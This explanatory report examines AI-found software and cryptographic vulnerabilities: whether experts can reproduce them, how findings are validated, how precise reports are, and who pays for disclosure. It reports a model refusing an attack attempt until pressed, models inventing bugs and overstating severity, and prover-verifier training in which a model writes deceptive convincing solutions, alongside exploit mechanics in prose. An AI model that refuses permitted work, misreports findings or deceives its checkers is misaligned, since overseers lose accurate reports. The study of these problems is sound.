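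That sample could reveal a large difference between the two groups of flaws. If experts found 60 percent of the human-found flaws after the first hint but only 30 percent of the AI-found ones, the gap would probably not be due to chance. A difference between 50 and 40 percent would be too small to trust. Even the larger gap should be treated with some caution, because one unusually difficult flaw would affect all five attempts at it.

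Five experts are too few to show that any particular flaw is out of reach. If each expert had a 45 percent chance of finding a flaw, all five would still miss it about one time in 20. Ruling out even a 10 percent chance with similar confidence would take about 30 failures. The researchers could start with five experts for each flaw, then give the flaws that all five missed to a much larger group.

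They would also need to choose the AI-found flaws carefully. A random sample would show what the model usually finds, but it could miss rare exceptions. If five of 271 findings were beyond human reach, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them only about one time in six. Engineers who had read all the reports should nominate the strangest ones for additional tests.

Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the gap between models and experts was growing, as long as the experts, time limits and programs stayed as similar as possible. If experts usually needed to be told only the file to find the flaws one model had found, but needed to be told the type of flaw to find its successor's, the newer model would be finding flaws that were harder for people to see.

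If an expert found an AI-discovered flaw without help, that would show the flaw is within human reach. Failure would be harder to interpret. If experts missed the flaw in a week but found it once they knew the file, the result would not refute Mozilla's claim, because an attacker can spend months searching. There would be serious reason to doubt the claim if about 30 suitable specialists knew the function and the type of flaw but still could not find it after weeks of work, even though they had found comparable human-discovered flaws with less help. Another specialist might still succeed, but Mozilla would then need to find such a specialist, or at least explain how someone could have found the flaw.

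## Could software contain flaws that no person can understand?

If experts could not understand a flaw even with a full report, maintainers could not be sure that a repair had fixed the cause. Holley wrote in Mozilla's April post that some commentators expect future models to find new forms of vulnerability that "defy our current comprehension", but that Mozilla does not.

Holley argues that people design software like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about whether it is correct. He concludes that its complexity is limited, its defects are finite, and defenders can eventually find them all. His argument also depends on the unstated premise that people who understand a piece of code can understand whatever is wrong with it.

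A reader called rgmoore worried on LWN that people will have to trust tools about flaws they cannot follow. Another reader, cypherpunks2, answered that no model will "pull noncausality out of its hat to flip a bit", meaning that every flaw has causes someone can trace. That is true, but a person who has traced ten thousand small steps may still not understand why together they allow a break-in.

### What "finite" guarantees

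A real computer has limited memory, so a program running on it can only be in a finite number of states, but that number can be enormous. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien imagines a toy computer with 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, or 256 kilobytes. Its memory has 2 to the power of 2,097,152 possible states, a number 631,306 digits long. Nobody could check such a machine state by state, and a modern phone has many thousands of times more memory.

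The supply of known defects is also large. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) notes that Google's OSS-Fuzz project had helped fix more than 10,000 flaws in 1,000 projects by August 2023. Unit 42's NOVA system still found thousands more in 2026, and developers keep adding new ones. Root Evidence's *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher*, a post on a security company's blog, disputes Holley's "find them all" on similar grounds. Its author expects that software will always contain some vulnerabilities and guesses that clearing the backlog will take at least a decade.

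A universal bug-finder is also mathematically impossible. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. His theorem extends Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program ever reveals a password. For any program A, we could write a new program that runs A in isolation and reveals a password once A stops. The new program reveals the password only if A stops, so the checker could also determine whether A stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

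The theorem has limited relevance to human understanding. It concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and a single procedure that must handle every program. A person can still prove that one particular program is safe, especially if its designers wrote it with a proof in mind. The limit applies to both AI models and people, so it gives no reason to expect flaws that only a model could grasp. It is a reason not to read "find them all" literally, because when a model's search finds nothing, no general method can confirm that no flaws remain.

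### Exploits as programs for an unintended machine

Dullien's theory of exploitation challenges the premise about modules more strongly. A programmer has an intended machine in mind, which moves only between meaningful states. The program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can also hold countless combinations of values that mean nothing in the design, which Dullien calls weird states. A bug lets an attacker push the computer into one of them. The program then keeps applying its ordinary operations to meaningless data, so each of the attacker's inputs acts as an instruction to a machine that nobody designed, and an exploit is a program written in those instructions.

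Dullien's example is a small server that stores pairs of passwords and secrets. When someone sends a password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. He wrote two versions and asked what an attacker could do by changing a single bit of memory.

One version stores the pairs in a linked list, where a third number beside each pair gives the location of the next pair. The attacker changes one of these location numbers to point one cell too far along, which makes the server treat a secret the attacker stored earlier as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the server accepts it and deletes what it treats as the matching pair. The deletion overwrites another user's password with 12, a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends 12 and receives the other user's secret.

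Anyone can work through this attack on paper, although nothing in the server's design reveals it. The other version stores the pairs in a plain array. Dullien proves that anything an attacker gains by changing one bit in that version could also be gained by sending about 10,000 extra ordinary messages. This gives Holley some support, since it shows that designers can choose structures that make software easier to reason about and harder to attack.

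But modules are part of how software is designed to work. If a memory error in one module lets an attacker alter another module's data, people can no longer reason about the two separately. Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, reports that the most effective exploit techniques reuse a system's own abstractions. It describes exploitability as an "endemic property of the target" rather than simply the result of a programmer's error. Holley's premise is therefore a better guide to how software should behave than to what an attacker can make it do.

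A flaw can span more than one module without involving a memory error. NOVA found 1,280 flaws in packages that other software depends on, and 4,141 cases in which an application's code reached one of these vulnerable packages. For 2,776 findings, it triggered the flaw from the application itself. These interactions were simple and easy to explain once someone had traced the path. The Firefox legend bug, which combined several distant parts of the browser, was much more intricate, but engineers could still understand it.

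People are worse at judging what an attacker could do with a flaw. Dullien says even experts routinely get this wrong, and cites bugs in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache that much of the profession had thought harmless. The PHP developers' judgement in 2024 is another example. Dullien suggests this may be because a vulnerability gives the attacker a programming language for a computer nobody has programmed before, and the attacker has to learn it by experiment.

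Under his theory, maintainers also don't need to understand the exploits for a vulnerability in order to fix it. A single vulnerability probably allows an endless number of exploits, but a maintainer who knows how the program enters the weird state can prevent that without studying any of them. An exploit that is very hard to understand could therefore depend on an ordinary flaw.

### Demonstration and explanation

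A flaw can be very hard to find and still easy to demonstrate. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number may be impossible in practice, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer. Similarly, an attacker's input may take months to find but only a second to run.

A short demonstration doesn't guarantee a short explanation. A demonstration shows that something goes wrong, while an explanation also lets a specialist predict what would prevent it. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models attack cryptographic schemes, relies on demonstration. The model submits a script that plays a game against a program holding a secret, and the script can win even if nobody knows why it works.

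The two usually go together in ordinary software, because people can inspect a program as it runs. The rowspan bug in Firefox, for example, had a tiny test file and could be explained in a few sentences. Flaws that people could not understand would be most likely where inspecting a running program doesn't help, and cryptography is an obvious place to look.

### Flaws in cryptographic algorithms

Cryptographic algorithms are a hard test for Holley's unstated premise. The full description of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, takes only a few dozen pages, and specialists have studied it since the late 1990s. They understand every operation, but nobody can work out all the consequences, which is partly why the cipher is useful.

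In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found flaws in cryptographic algorithms, rather than in the code that implements them. The more serious flaw affected HAWK, a digital signature scheme that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, people had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, and the model found its attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had noticed. One AI agent dismissed this approach as infeasible before another worked out how to exploit the symmetry.

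People evidently understood the result, because HAWK's designers confirmed it and withdrew the scheme from the US standards competition. The newsletter zkSecurity describes the attack as an application of known tricks, and the Firefox bugs likewise involved known mechanisms. HAWK was also a young design. Léo Ducas, one of its creators, told Leiden University (2026) that the team had wanted to explore a completely new direction and have people test it seriously.

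The model's second attack was on a weakened form of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack removes one of the guesses an attacker must make and is 200 to 800 times better than earlier attacks. The model at first refused to try, on the grounds that no further improvement was possible, and looked for new ideas only after a researcher pressed it. These models have learned human opinions about what is possible along with human techniques. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI and cryptanalysis, also reports that AI agents give up too early when published work describes a route as blocked.

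The same paper argues that agents already devise new attacks, and that in the longer term they may exceed human cognitive limits and invent new approaches to cryptanalysis. Even if agents do invent such an approach, people might still understand it after seeing it.

A result from November gives some idea of how that might happen. Unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for encryption and signatures that are meant to withstand quantum computers. Their security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and both use lattices with extra algebraic structure to make the schemes more efficient. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had quoted the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme behind ML-KEM, as stating that the best known attacks made no use of this structure, but Claude's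 attack uses it.

Claude's attack matters because the number of steps it takes grows quasi-polynomially as keys get longer, which is much slower than exponential growth. With an exponential attack, doubling the key size roughly squares the number of steps, so an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take 2²⁰⁰. If a quasi-polynomial attack took *n* to the power of log₂ *n* steps, for example, doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the number from 2¹⁰⁰ to only 2¹²¹. A quasi-polynomial attack must eventually take fewer steps than an exponential one, but perhaps only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses.

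According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, outside reviewers estimated that the attack could not break even the smallest versions of the two standards with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Nobody can demonstrate the attack on a real key, so people have to rely entirely on the explanation.

The reviewers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which has 21 members, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic shared the work with several members on 16 November. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) identified the kind of structure the attack exploits, explained why the attack does not threaten current systems, and predicted that someone would soon improve the attack. The group called its assessment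 initial, and summarising a proof is easier than mastering it. Still, the specialists could relate a result they had not found themselves to what they already knew.

They also learned something reassuring, because the same papers strengthened the theoretical case for lattices without the extra structure. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its overall confidence in unstructured ones. This differs from rgmoore's picture of people forced to trust a tool they cannot follow.

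### Hardware and new classes of flaw

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of flaw in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. For example, a program may check that a requested position lies inside a list before reading from it. The processor may predict that the check will pass and read from that position before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read has already left a trace in the cache, a small and very fast memory. An attacker can time later reads to find out what the cache contains, and gradually work out data that the program should have kept secret.

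The source code in this example contains the right check in the right place, so a reviewer who understood that module perfectly would have approved it. The flaw arises from the interaction between the program and the processor, and people had overlooked this whole class of flaws since processors began guessing this way in the 1990s. Spectre is therefore a counterexample to the idea that people can find every flaw by reasoning about well-designed modules. But people found it before language models could help, and its basic mechanism takes one paragraph to explain.

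Reading one row of a memory chip many times in quick succession can change bits in the rows beside it, an effect called Rowhammer. According to Dullien, many experts wrongly thought that attacks based on such random bit changes were impossible.

AI's record in this area is harder to judge. The Firefox and PHP flaws were all in software, so they reveal little about whether a model could find another processor flaw like Spectre. IBM's *Anthropic's most powerful AI raises the stakes for cybersecurity* reports that Mythos can analyse compiled programs, the instructions a processor receives, without the source code. Compiled code is closer than source code to what the hardware does, but it does not record what the processor guesses.

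Root Evidence doubts that AI will reliably discover entirely new attack techniques before people do. It points out that programmers once regarded writing past the end of a block of memory as an ordinary bug, until people learned to use it to take control of a system. The categories of flaw reported for NOVA are all familiar, such as missing permission checks and injected commands, which fits this doubt. But they are weak evidence, because anyone sorting flaws into familiar categories may put a new kind under the nearest old one. The attack on weakened AES and the kernel techniques that OpenAI labelled previously unknown are some evidence against Root Evidence's view.

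### Long chains and the chess study

A flaw could also involve too many steps for a person to understand. IBM reports that, according to Anthropic, Mythos linked several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn ordinary access into complete control of a machine. People make sense of chains like this by grouping the steps. They might describe one group as a way to read protected memory and another as a way to change a user's privileges, and then forget the details.

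Grouping steps fails if they have no intermediate purpose that a person can recognise. Computers have produced something like this in chess, where some endings with only seven pieces take more than 500 moves to win against perfect defence. Anyone can check that each move is legal, and the computer's tables prove that the sequence wins, but even strong players struggle to say what many of the moves achieve.

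*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than they do and taught itself the game without studying human play. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal calculations that corresponded to plans on the board. They kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

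Four grandmasters first tried puzzles based on these patterns without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
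| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their comments suggest that they were doing more than copying. In one position AlphaZero advanced a pawn and left its own king exposed, against the usual advice. A grandmaster called the move "not natural" but could explain what it gained. The player who studied another pattern, playing for space while behind in material, did not learn it. That player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but failed to find it in another puzzle afterwards.

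The percentages come from small numbers, about 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 afterwards, and the fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group took both tests without the lesson. The researchers had also discarded patterns that they could not teach to another AI system. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of the patterns a superhuman program uses, but not that they could learn all of them.

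Some differences between software and chess should make an AI's discoveries easier for people to understand, and others could make them harder. Language models learn from human writing, so their ideas should usually be closer to ours than AlphaZero's were. Engineers can also change a program and see whether an attack still works. But Schut and colleagues could teach each chess pattern through several examples, whereas a strange vulnerability might occur only once. A chess player can also see everything that matters on the board, while Spectre depended on events inside the processor that do not appear in the program's code.

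### Code written by AI

Holley's argument depends on people continuing to write software that people can understand, as Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote. Mozilla warns there that as AI does more of the programming, codebases may "surpass human comprehension", and bugs may become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. It calls human comprehensibility an essential property to maintain, especially in browsers and operating systems. Velasco, in *Firefox Maker Mozilla Says AI Could End the Era of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, sees this risk as the main threat to Mozilla's hopeful forecast, and adds that many projects lack Mozilla's resources.

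AI-written code already has a poor reputation for security. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, describes programs that people generate on demand as generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the models learned from insecure code and partly because users don't understand security. It also says the models are improving, and that finding vulnerabilities automatically should make it easier to train them to write safer code.

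Insecure code can still be easy to understand. If an AI-written program forgets to check a user's permissions, any competent reviewer can understand the flaw. Mozilla is worried about programs whose structure no longer makes sense to the people responsible for them. Neither Mozilla nor Schneier measures how close AI-written code has come to that. Researchers could measure this by giving engineers modules written by people and by models, and asking them to predict what each would do with unusual inputs. If predictions about the models' code got worse from year to year, Holley's first premise would be becoming less true.

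AI-written code could also make it harder to say what counts as a flaw. Dullien points out that defining a software flaw requires some idea of what the correct program would have been. An LWN reader called farnz thinks language models are good at finding bugs because they detect code that no human could plausibly have intended. If a model writes a program from a one-line request, perhaps nobody ever decided how it should behave in most situations. Engineers might then understand exactly what the program does and still disagree about whether a particular behavior is a vulnerability.

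## How can a finding be checked before anyone understands it?

An engineer can know that a flaw is real before knowing why it happens. For example, if a test file makes Firefox use memory it has already released, Firefox has a bug. Mozilla's engineers often started with a working test and a partly wrong explanation from the model.

A working test does not show how severe a flaw is, what causes it, or whether a proposed repair removes the cause. Automated checks are much worse at answering these questions than at confirming that the flaw is real.

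### Mozilla's pipeline, step by step

First, people and automated signals select a file or function, and the harness prompts the model with the claim that it contains a bug. Each search runs on its own temporary virtual machine. The model might output the hypothesis, for example, that Firefox's limit on table cells does not cover one special value. At this stage the hypothesis is unproven, and the prompt encourages false ones because it asserts that there is a bug even though many of the files may contain none. This is tolerable because the later steps don't rely on the model's claims.

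The model then builds a test case, a specific input that should make Firefox fail if the suspected flaw is real. For the table bug, the test page adds more than 65,535 rows. Other flaws need more elaborate tests. According to Mozilla, one test imitated a malicious server by intercepting Firefox's calls to a system library, and another altered Firefox's colour picker to simulate a user choosing a colour.

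A model that can change the program it is testing could create the failure it is looking for. When the model looks for a way out of Firefox's sandbox, Mozilla lets it change only source code that runs inside the sandboxed process. These changes are fair because the test assumes that the attacker already controls that process. The result applies only to an attacker with that much control, and someone has to judge whether that assumption is realistic.

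Next, the harness runs the test and checks for memory errors. Mozilla uses AddressSanitizer, which places off-limits zones around blocks of memory and tracks blocks the program has released. If the program touches either, AddressSanitizer stops it and reports where. The report proves that the error happened with that input in that version of Firefox, but not that an attacker could use the error to take control. The place where Firefox stopped may also be far from the original mistake in the code.

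A run that triggers no error proves even less, because the test may be faulty or the flaw may depend on timing. One of Mozilla's published tests sends Firefox thousands of certificate hashes to prolong a race between two operations, which gives the error time to occur. A less inventive test might have missed the same flaw. So when the harness discards suspicions it cannot reproduce, it removes most false alarms and probably some real flaws.

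Finally, the system merges duplicates and compares what remains with bugs Mozilla already knows about. One mistake can cause crashes in several places, and two different mistakes can cause crashes in the same place. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) describes this matching as the hardest part of scaling the study, which ran 24 combinations of model and harness on one codebase. Models described the same cause in different words, and some reports combined several causes. Any count of bugs, including Mozilla's 271, depends partly on how accurate this matching is.

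### When nothing crashes

AddressSanitizer can check any program because no program should ever access memory outside the blocks it currently holds. It can detect a violation in Firefox without a description of what Firefox is meant to do. Logic flaws break rules specific to one program, so someone must first say what that program was meant to do. Help Net Security makes this point about the 92 percent of NOVA's unpublished findings that fall outside the categories fuzzers handle well.

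In Firefox's wallpaper bug, the main process did exactly what it was programmed to do. A harness can easily send the main process an image from a sandboxed process, but the result doesn't show whether Firefox should have accepted the image.

Galea Curmi and Wilde describe a similar flaw in the program they studied, which they call Conduit to hide its identity. Conduit forwards requests to companies that provide AI models. A request could name its destination server, and Conduit would send its login credentials there along with the request. A test on a local copy confirmed this. But the attack works only if the operator has not filled in a list of trusted servers, and a maintainer might reply that every operator should. Galea Curmi and Wilde accept that maintainers may regard some of their findings as acceptable risks, or may already block them with defences outside the code.

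A model that reports a possible logic flaw may also write the rule that its test checks. If that rule misstates the intended design, the test can succeed even though the finding is false. A written security policy, or a maintainer's statement of what each user may do, would be a more independent source for the rule. Deciding whether a crash is a vulnerability may also require such a rule. Galea Curmi and Wilde count a crash caused by an attacker's input as a vulnerability, but treat the same crash caused by a faulty internal settings file as an ordinary bug.

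They grade the evidence for each finding on six levels.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| T0 | A model reports the flaw |
| T1 | The same model still believes the report after rereading the code |
| T2 | A different model reviews the report and does not refute it |
| T3 | A working test reproduces the flaw on a local copy |
| T4 | The test succeeds on the vulnerable code and fails on the repaired code |
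| T5 | A maintainer or a CVE record confirms the flaw |

T3 is already strong evidence of a memory-safety bug. A T3 or T4 test for a logic flaw can still depend on a mistaken idea of what the program should allow, so the maintainer's confirmation at T5 adds much more for logic flaws.

### How often the reports are right

Lbath and colleagues cite three high figures for precision, each from a different kind of judge.

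| System | Precision | Who confirmed the findings | Findings checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90.6% | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | 1,752 |
| Aikido Attack | 96% | Doyensec, a security consultancy paid by Aikido | About 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, version 0813 | 94.5% | A second model, plus a working test | About 53 in each of two runs |

The Mythos Preview figure comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gives selected partners access to the model. Of the 1,752 findings, 1,587 were valid and 165, about one in eleven, failed. With a sample this large, chance would move the failure rate by only about 1.4 percentage points either way.

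How Anthropic chose the sample matters more. The 1,752 findings in it came from 6,202 in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. At the same error rate, about 580 of the 6,202 would be false. The true number could be higher if the reviewers began with the clearest cases. The rate is also weak evidence about the model's other 16,817 findings, which it had rated medium or low.

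Later evidence is harder to interpret. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed findings. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt the precision figure, by then 91.4 percent. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring files. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, but only one was a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives.

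The ledger is less damaging than it looks. Maintainers can reject a false report much faster than they can fix a real flaw, and Anthropic may have withdrawn some findings for other reasons. Even if all 245 were false, they would make up 9 percent of the ledger's 2,736 findings, close to the error rate that Anthropic reports. But another 2,096 had no recorded outcome, so the share could rise. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to judge its figures.

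Aikido's figure comes from a careful but very small test. In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer picked two web applications at random from a list of 442. Doyensec's staff checked every finding by hand, and colleagues reviewed their verdicts. Aikido reports 49 real findings and a false-positive rate of 4 percent, which implies about two false reports. With so few findings, the system's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 99 percent. Carettoni and Trummer say that two applications are too few to generalise from.

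No maintainer had to confirm the DeepSeek findings, and the 94.5 percent figure covers only those left after the model rejected its own weaker reports. Figures like this measure the whole pipeline, not the model alone. If Firefox engineer sfink remembers correctly, only about one in twenty raw candidates reached Mozilla's final list of 271, yet that list's precision was close to 100 percent.

### What precision leaves out

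A system that reports one obvious flaw and misses 99 others has perfect precision. Carettoni and Trummer deliberately didn't measure missed flaws, because nobody had a complete list for either application.

Aikido's test still shows that both systems missed many flaws. Aikido ran a competing product, XBOW, on the same two applications. XBOW found 31 real flaws with a false-positive rate of 3 percent. Aikido reports that only three of those were among the 49 its own system found, so its system missed 28 of XBOW's flaws and XBOW missed 46 of Aikido's. XBOW could log in with only one account, which may have kept it from finding flaws that involve two users.

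Galea Curmi and Wilde provide a better comparison. They ran 24 combinations of model and harness on Conduit, twice each, and found 265 distinct security flaws. The table shows the precision of four of these combinations and the share of the 265 flaws each one found.

| Model | Precision | Share of the 265 flaws found in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, version 0813 | 94.5% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, version 0423 | 73.7% | 36% |
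| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1% | 45% |
| GLM-5.3 | 85.0% | 60% |

Version 0813 of DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest precision of all 24, but found less than a quarter of the known flaws. The earlier version found more real flaws but made far more false reports. The models ran in different harnesses, so the table compares combinations of model and harness. The percentages in the last column are upper limits, because Conduit may contain flaws that none of the runs found.

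Part of the difference comes from how strictly each model rejects its own reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde checked 1,232 reports that twelve of the models had rejected and found that 680 were real, but the model had often kept another report of the same flaw. After merging duplicates, the researchers found that the models had rejected about 10 percent of the real defects they had reported.

The newer DeepSeek version discarded about 23 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol discarded less than 2 percent at nearly the same precision. A buyer could not see this difference from the precision figures alone.

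### Severity and root cause

Experts often disagree with a model about how severe a real flaw is. The model rated all 1,752 of the Mythos Preview findings high or critical, but the reviewers agreed on only 1,094, or 62.4 percent. They judged another 493 to be real but less serious. Garrity found a similar gap among findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there.

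Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that models overstate severity when they lack information about some of the defences around a program, such as a firewall that blocks the attack. Severity ratings also depend on the scoring standard. Help Net Security reports that a little over a quarter of NOVA's findings rate high or critical under version 3.1 of the common severity scale, compared with nearly two-fifths under version 4.0.

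A test case also doesn't establish the cause of a failure, because it shows only one way to make the program fail. Engineers can check a proposed explanation by testing what it predicts about other inputs and repairs, even if the explanation came from a model they don't trust.

The weakness in Conduit had several parts. An old route skipped the check on the destination, and elsewhere the check covered only one spelling of a field's name. Conduit also followed redirects automatically, so an approved server could send a request to an unapproved one.

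If a developer added the missing check to the old route and changed nothing else, a test that used that route would stop working. That would satisfy level T4, and all of Conduit's ordinary tests could still pass, but an attacker could still use the other spelling or a redirect. Galea Curmi and Wilde recommend checking the final address at one point, just before Conduit sends anything, and turning off automatic redirects.

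### Whether a repair is right

Lbath and colleagues define a correct patch as one that removes the cause of the vulnerability without breaking the software. They say a correct patch must pass the tests and block the original proof of vulnerability, but that doing so does not prove a patch correct. People have long written patches that fall short. In a 2017 study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

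AI models can review patches as well as write them. Lbath and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of fixes for published vulnerabilities, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading 85 percent of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that the judge can tell correct patches from incorrect ones, because if 90 percent of the patches were correct, a judge that approved every patch without reading it would agree with the human 90 percent of the time.

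The useful figures are the share of bad patches the judge accepts and the share of good ones it rejects. Suppose it is right 85 percent of the time on both kinds. Out of 1,000 patches, 100 of them bad, it would accept 765 good and 15 bad ones. Only about 2 percent of the accepted patches would be bad, compared with 10 percent of the original set, but the judge would also reject 135 good patches. A judge with the same overall accuracy would be much more dangerous if most of its mistakes were accepting bad patches.

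Results from real software can miss incomplete fixes. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that repairs vulnerabilities for partner organisations, reversed only 0.53 percent of its fixes. Lbath and colleagues treat this as expert-level work. But organisations usually reverse a fix because it broke something, and an incomplete fix may break nothing. The low rate is therefore good evidence that the fixes were safe to install, but weaker evidence that they removed the causes of the vulnerabilities. Most published results on checking patches also come from the developers of the systems involved. Lbath and colleagues list developing checkers with known error rates as one of the field's open problems.

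### Formal proofs

A formal proof can settle some questions about a program that tests cannot, because a proof can cover every input of a certain kind, while a test covers only one. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an especially good use of language models because their mistakes do little harm. A proof checker, a small program that people have verified, examines every step. If it rejects the proof, the model tries again, and if it accepts the proof, people know the proof is valid without having to understand it.

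People do have to understand what a proof shows. Many proofs cover only inputs up to a fixed size. For example, Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of proofs that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries cannot crash on inputs within such a limit. A proof about Firefox's tables that covered up to 1,000 rows could be valid and still miss the rowspan bug, which appears only above 65,535 rows.

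"This program never crashes" is also an unusually easy property to state, because it applies to any program. To prove that Conduit sends credentials only to the right servers, someone would have to define which servers are right, which is the same problem that logic flaws pose. Lbath and colleagues mention a benchmark on which models were weak at writing code, specification and proof together. They also cite earlier research in which formally verified systems failed mostly where they connected to unverified parts.

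Formal verification can still find flaws that a model's search misses. Category Labs says that formally verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. A failed attempt to prove a property can show an engineer the case that breaks it.

### Explanations that people can check

Maintainers still need explanations when no test or proof can settle whether a finding is real. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. In 63 percent of cases involving naturally occurring errors, human reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by people. The model also invented some bugs. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

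Another OpenAI team that year tried prover-verifier training, in which a strong model learned to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. The strong model sometimes played a deceptive role and wrote convincing wrong solutions, so the weaker one had to learn to catch them. Training the strong model this way made people working under time pressure better at judging its helpful solutions but worse at judging its deceptive ones.

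By 2026, researchers were building similar checks into vulnerability work. When a model in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study rechecks a report, it must restate where the attacker's input enters, what harm it causes and what the attacker already controls. If it rejects the report, it must name the defence that blocks the attack. A maintainer can check these claims against the code. Galea Curmi and Wilde still don't treat the model's recheck as proof, because earlier research found that superficial features of text can sway AI judges.

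Lbath and colleagues used a related method to grade published evidence about AI systems rather than individual bugs. One AI agent argued for higher grades and another for lower ones. A third agent judged their proposals without knowing which agent had made each, accepting 34 and rejecting 30. Every grade also needed a supporting quotation, and a script found 99.6 percent of the quotations word for word in the sources.

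Accurate quotations did not guarantee good judgements. When two of the researchers first graded 16 items, they agreed with the agents' main rating on only 10. After they clarified their grading rules and reran the system, agreement rose to 15 of 16, although this time they were reviewing the agents' answers instead of grading from scratch. The agents needed a clearer statement of what the researchers wanted, much as a test for a logic flaw needs a statement of what the program should do.

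Neither study measured whether a model's explanation helps a maintainer reach the right verdict on a vulnerability. Researchers could test this by giving maintainers real and false reports, some with the model's explanation and some with only the test case. They would need to count mistakes on the false reports separately, since a persuasive explanation might help maintainers handle real flaws faster but lead them to accept more false reports.

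## Who has to check, explain and fix what AI finds?

Before language models could help find vulnerabilities, researchers who found serious ones usually had only a few to report. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher told the maintainer privately and allowed a fixed period, commonly 90 days, for a fix before publishing the details. The maintainer checked the report, wrote and tested a fix, and released it. Companies that packaged the software passed the fix on, and the people who ran the software installed it.

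Lbath and colleagues point out that this practice is based on the assumption that flaws are found rarely enough that nobody else is likely to find the same one during those 90 days. Another assumption is that the maintainer has time to deal with each report. A finder with a good model can send thousands of reports, and other finders with similar models may already have found some of the same flaws.

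### What a report costs, and who pays

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of a search for vulnerabilities into five parts:

*C*(total) = *C*(generate) + *C*(validate) + *C*(impact) + *C*(repair) + *C*(triage)

The first part covers producing candidate reports, the second covers confirming them and removing duplicates, and the third covers showing what an attacker could do. The fourth covers preparing a patch and tests, and the last covers the recipient's work of prioritising, reviewing and releasing the repair. Pesoli and colleagues treat validation as part of producing a finding, which makes it the finder's job.

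Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate reports, of which 100 are real. Checking each report takes an hour, and reviewing and releasing each fix takes ten. If the finder sends every report unchecked, the maintainer has 2,000 hours of work. If the finder checks them first and sends only the real ones, the maintainer still has 1,000 hours of work, or about six months full-time, which is far too much for a volunteer.

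Maintainers have had to handle both valid and invalid reports. According to @IT, PHP's security team has published 15 CVE records since July 2026 and has dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. At curl, only about 5 percent of reports in 2025 proved valid. By October 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports, so the complaint was now about the number of reports rather than their quality.

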